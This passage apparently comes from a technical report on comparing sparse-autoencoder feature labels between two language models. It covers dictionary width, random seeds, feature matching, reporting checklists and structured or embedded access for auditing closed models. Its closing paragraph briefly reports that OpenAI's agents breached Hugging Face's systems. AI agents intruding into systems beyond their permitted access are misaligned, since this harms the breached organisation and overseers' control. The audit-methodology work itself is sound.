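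Dictionary width could also explain the gap. Suppose A's dictionary has 131,000 features and B's has 16,000. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the difference in scores between SAEs of these widths was half the gap here. If A also has an SAE with 16,000 features, the examiner can repeat the test with the closest feature in it. If that feature scores 0.79, the gap to B is only 0.03, less than one standard error. The examiner can then claim only that A's wider dictionary contains a better-described contracts feature. If no SAE of matching width exists, the examiner can't separate the effect of width from a difference between the models.

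Even SAEs of equal width differ when they start from different random seeds. Training a second SAE on model A with the same settings and a new seed controls for this. If its closest feature scores 0.78, retraining alone has moved the score by 0.06, so a gap of 0.08 between models is unremarkable. This step takes the most compute, and a single extra seed gives only a rough idea of the variation.

### Matching the features and trying new text

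The second SAE is also the control for the claim that the two models share a feature. The examiner aligns the two models' tokens and finds the feature in B's dictionary whose activations correlate best with those of A's feature. The highest of 16,000 correlations will be somewhat inflated by chance, so the examiner should choose the match on one half of the text and measure the correlation on the other half.

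Suppose A's feature has a correlation of 0.50 with its match in B and 0.75 with its match in A's second SAE. The features in A and B then overlap in activity, but less than the matched features from A's two SAEs do. If the match in B isn't the feature labelled "legal contracts", the shared label was misleading.

After matching, the examiner tests both labels on text unlike the corpus. For a contracts feature, this could include leases in other languages, emails that discuss a contract, and statutes with similar wording. If both features respond to English leases but only A's responds to Polish ones, the examiner can claim a match for English leases. To claim that the features have the same function, the examiner also needs to strengthen or switch off both of them.

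### What to report

The first five rows of the table are the reporting checklist from Van der Ben and colleagues. The other four rows are additions needed to compare models.

| Item | What to report | On the checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | name, size and kinds of text | yes |
| Sampling | number of activating examples and how they were selected | yes |
| Draws | number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation | yes |
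| Explainer | model name and version | yes |
| Stability | ICC, top-*k* overlap or both | yes |
| Scorer | model name, version and prompt | no |
| Windows | length, position of the active token, beginning-of-sequence token, source of the negatives | no |
| Dictionary | width, sparsity, layer and training text | no |
| Tokenizer alignment | how positions were matched and how much text failed to align | no |

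The checklist covers three of the factors that van der Ben and colleagues varied: the corpus, the draw and the explainer. It omits label wording, which they also varied. They kept the scorer and layer fixed, and they did not need to align tokenizers because they compared SAEs within one model at a time.

The name of a commercial scorer is not enough to repeat a test. Van der Ben and colleagues call theirs "Gemini Flash", a name Google has used for several generations of models. Even the same version may give different answers on a second run. When Chen scored identical inputs again with Jev, fewer than 10% of the token-level values matched exactly, although the two sets correlated at 0.995 or higher. Publishing the scorer's individual answers lets others check the arithmetic without rerunning the scorer.

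Researchers should also report each result alongside the score with shuffled labels and the score of the best explanation-free rule. In the example, the scores of 0.84 and 0.76 would appear with the shuffled-label scores of 0.51 and 0.50, the result on shared negatives, and the score from A's second SAE. A reader could then see that the gap persisted across eight draws but not when the negatives changed.

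### When one of the models is closed

Suppose model B is closed, and its developer has published only the label "legal contracts" and its score of 0.76. The examiner can conclude that an explainer wrote this label for some feature in some version of B, but can't compare the score with A's without the test passages. A missing label is weak evidence that B lacks a feature, because the developer chose which labels to publish.

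The version matters because developers maintain many checkpoints, fine-tuned variants and internal models. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct finding about one can mislead if people treat it as representative of the rest. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends clear and accurate model versioning. With it, an examiner could at least identify the model a label belongs to.

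Three kinds of release would allow stronger conclusions:

| Release | What outsiders could do | What would remain impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline settings | run the same pipeline on an open model | check B's label or score |
| Activations on a shared public text | relabel and rescore B's features, measure their density and correlate them with an open model's features | test other text or change a feature |
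| A scoring interface that returns a feature's activations on submitted text | test labels on new subjects and languages | test a feature's function, unless the interface also allows interventions |

A release of activations could be small. If 100 features are active on each of 10 million tokens, and each activation takes eight bytes to store the feature's number and the activation's value, the file would be about 8 gigabytes. It would also have to include each token's position in the text, so that outsiders could match up the two models' activations.

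Outsiders would have to trust that the activations are real. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied a similar problem with 1,500 small classifiers. They trained networks to detect when a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's hidden layers was decisive, and early layers helped most. A file of activations from one SAE wouldn't give outsiders that access.

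A scoring interface would let an examiner partly check the activations it returns. An activation can't depend on later text, so two passages with the same opening should produce the same activations on that opening. The examiner could submit such pairs among other passages. This would detect careless fabrication, but not a developer who consistently ran a different model.

Published proposals already describe similar interfaces. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager discuss giving researchers the minimum access they need through an API. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that exposes signals from inside a model without revealing its weights. The model would run on hardware designed to keep its contents confidential, and a controlled channel would limit what leaves the system. Returning the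 activations of a few features would be a narrow use of such an interface.

The main objections are trade secrets and privacy. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary API access lets outsiders infer characteristics of a model, extract training data or train a competing model on its answers. Activations could reveal more, especially if outsiders can submit unlimited text. A developer could limit the risk by offering a fixed list of features and capping the number of queries, but those limits would reduce what an examiner could find. Someone would also have to pay for the secure hardware and run the service. Mozilla recommends independent mediation of researcher access, which would add another organisation to fund.

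These releases require much less than full access to a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues include complete activations, gradients and output scores in their highest access level, and expect evaluators to need more than 20 business days to use them well. They report that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

More data can sometimes make up for less access. Goyal and colleagues found that data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, while access mattered more for detecting manipulated responses. They didn't test feature comparisons. More English passages would reduce the standard error of B's score but wouldn't show whether its feature responds to Polish contracts.

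Examiners could also work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get access comparable to that of employees who do similar work, on site or remotely. The evaluators could run the whole procedure on the closed model and publish only the results, though outsiders couldn't repeat the test. What they could test and publish would depend heavily on the terms of access. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.
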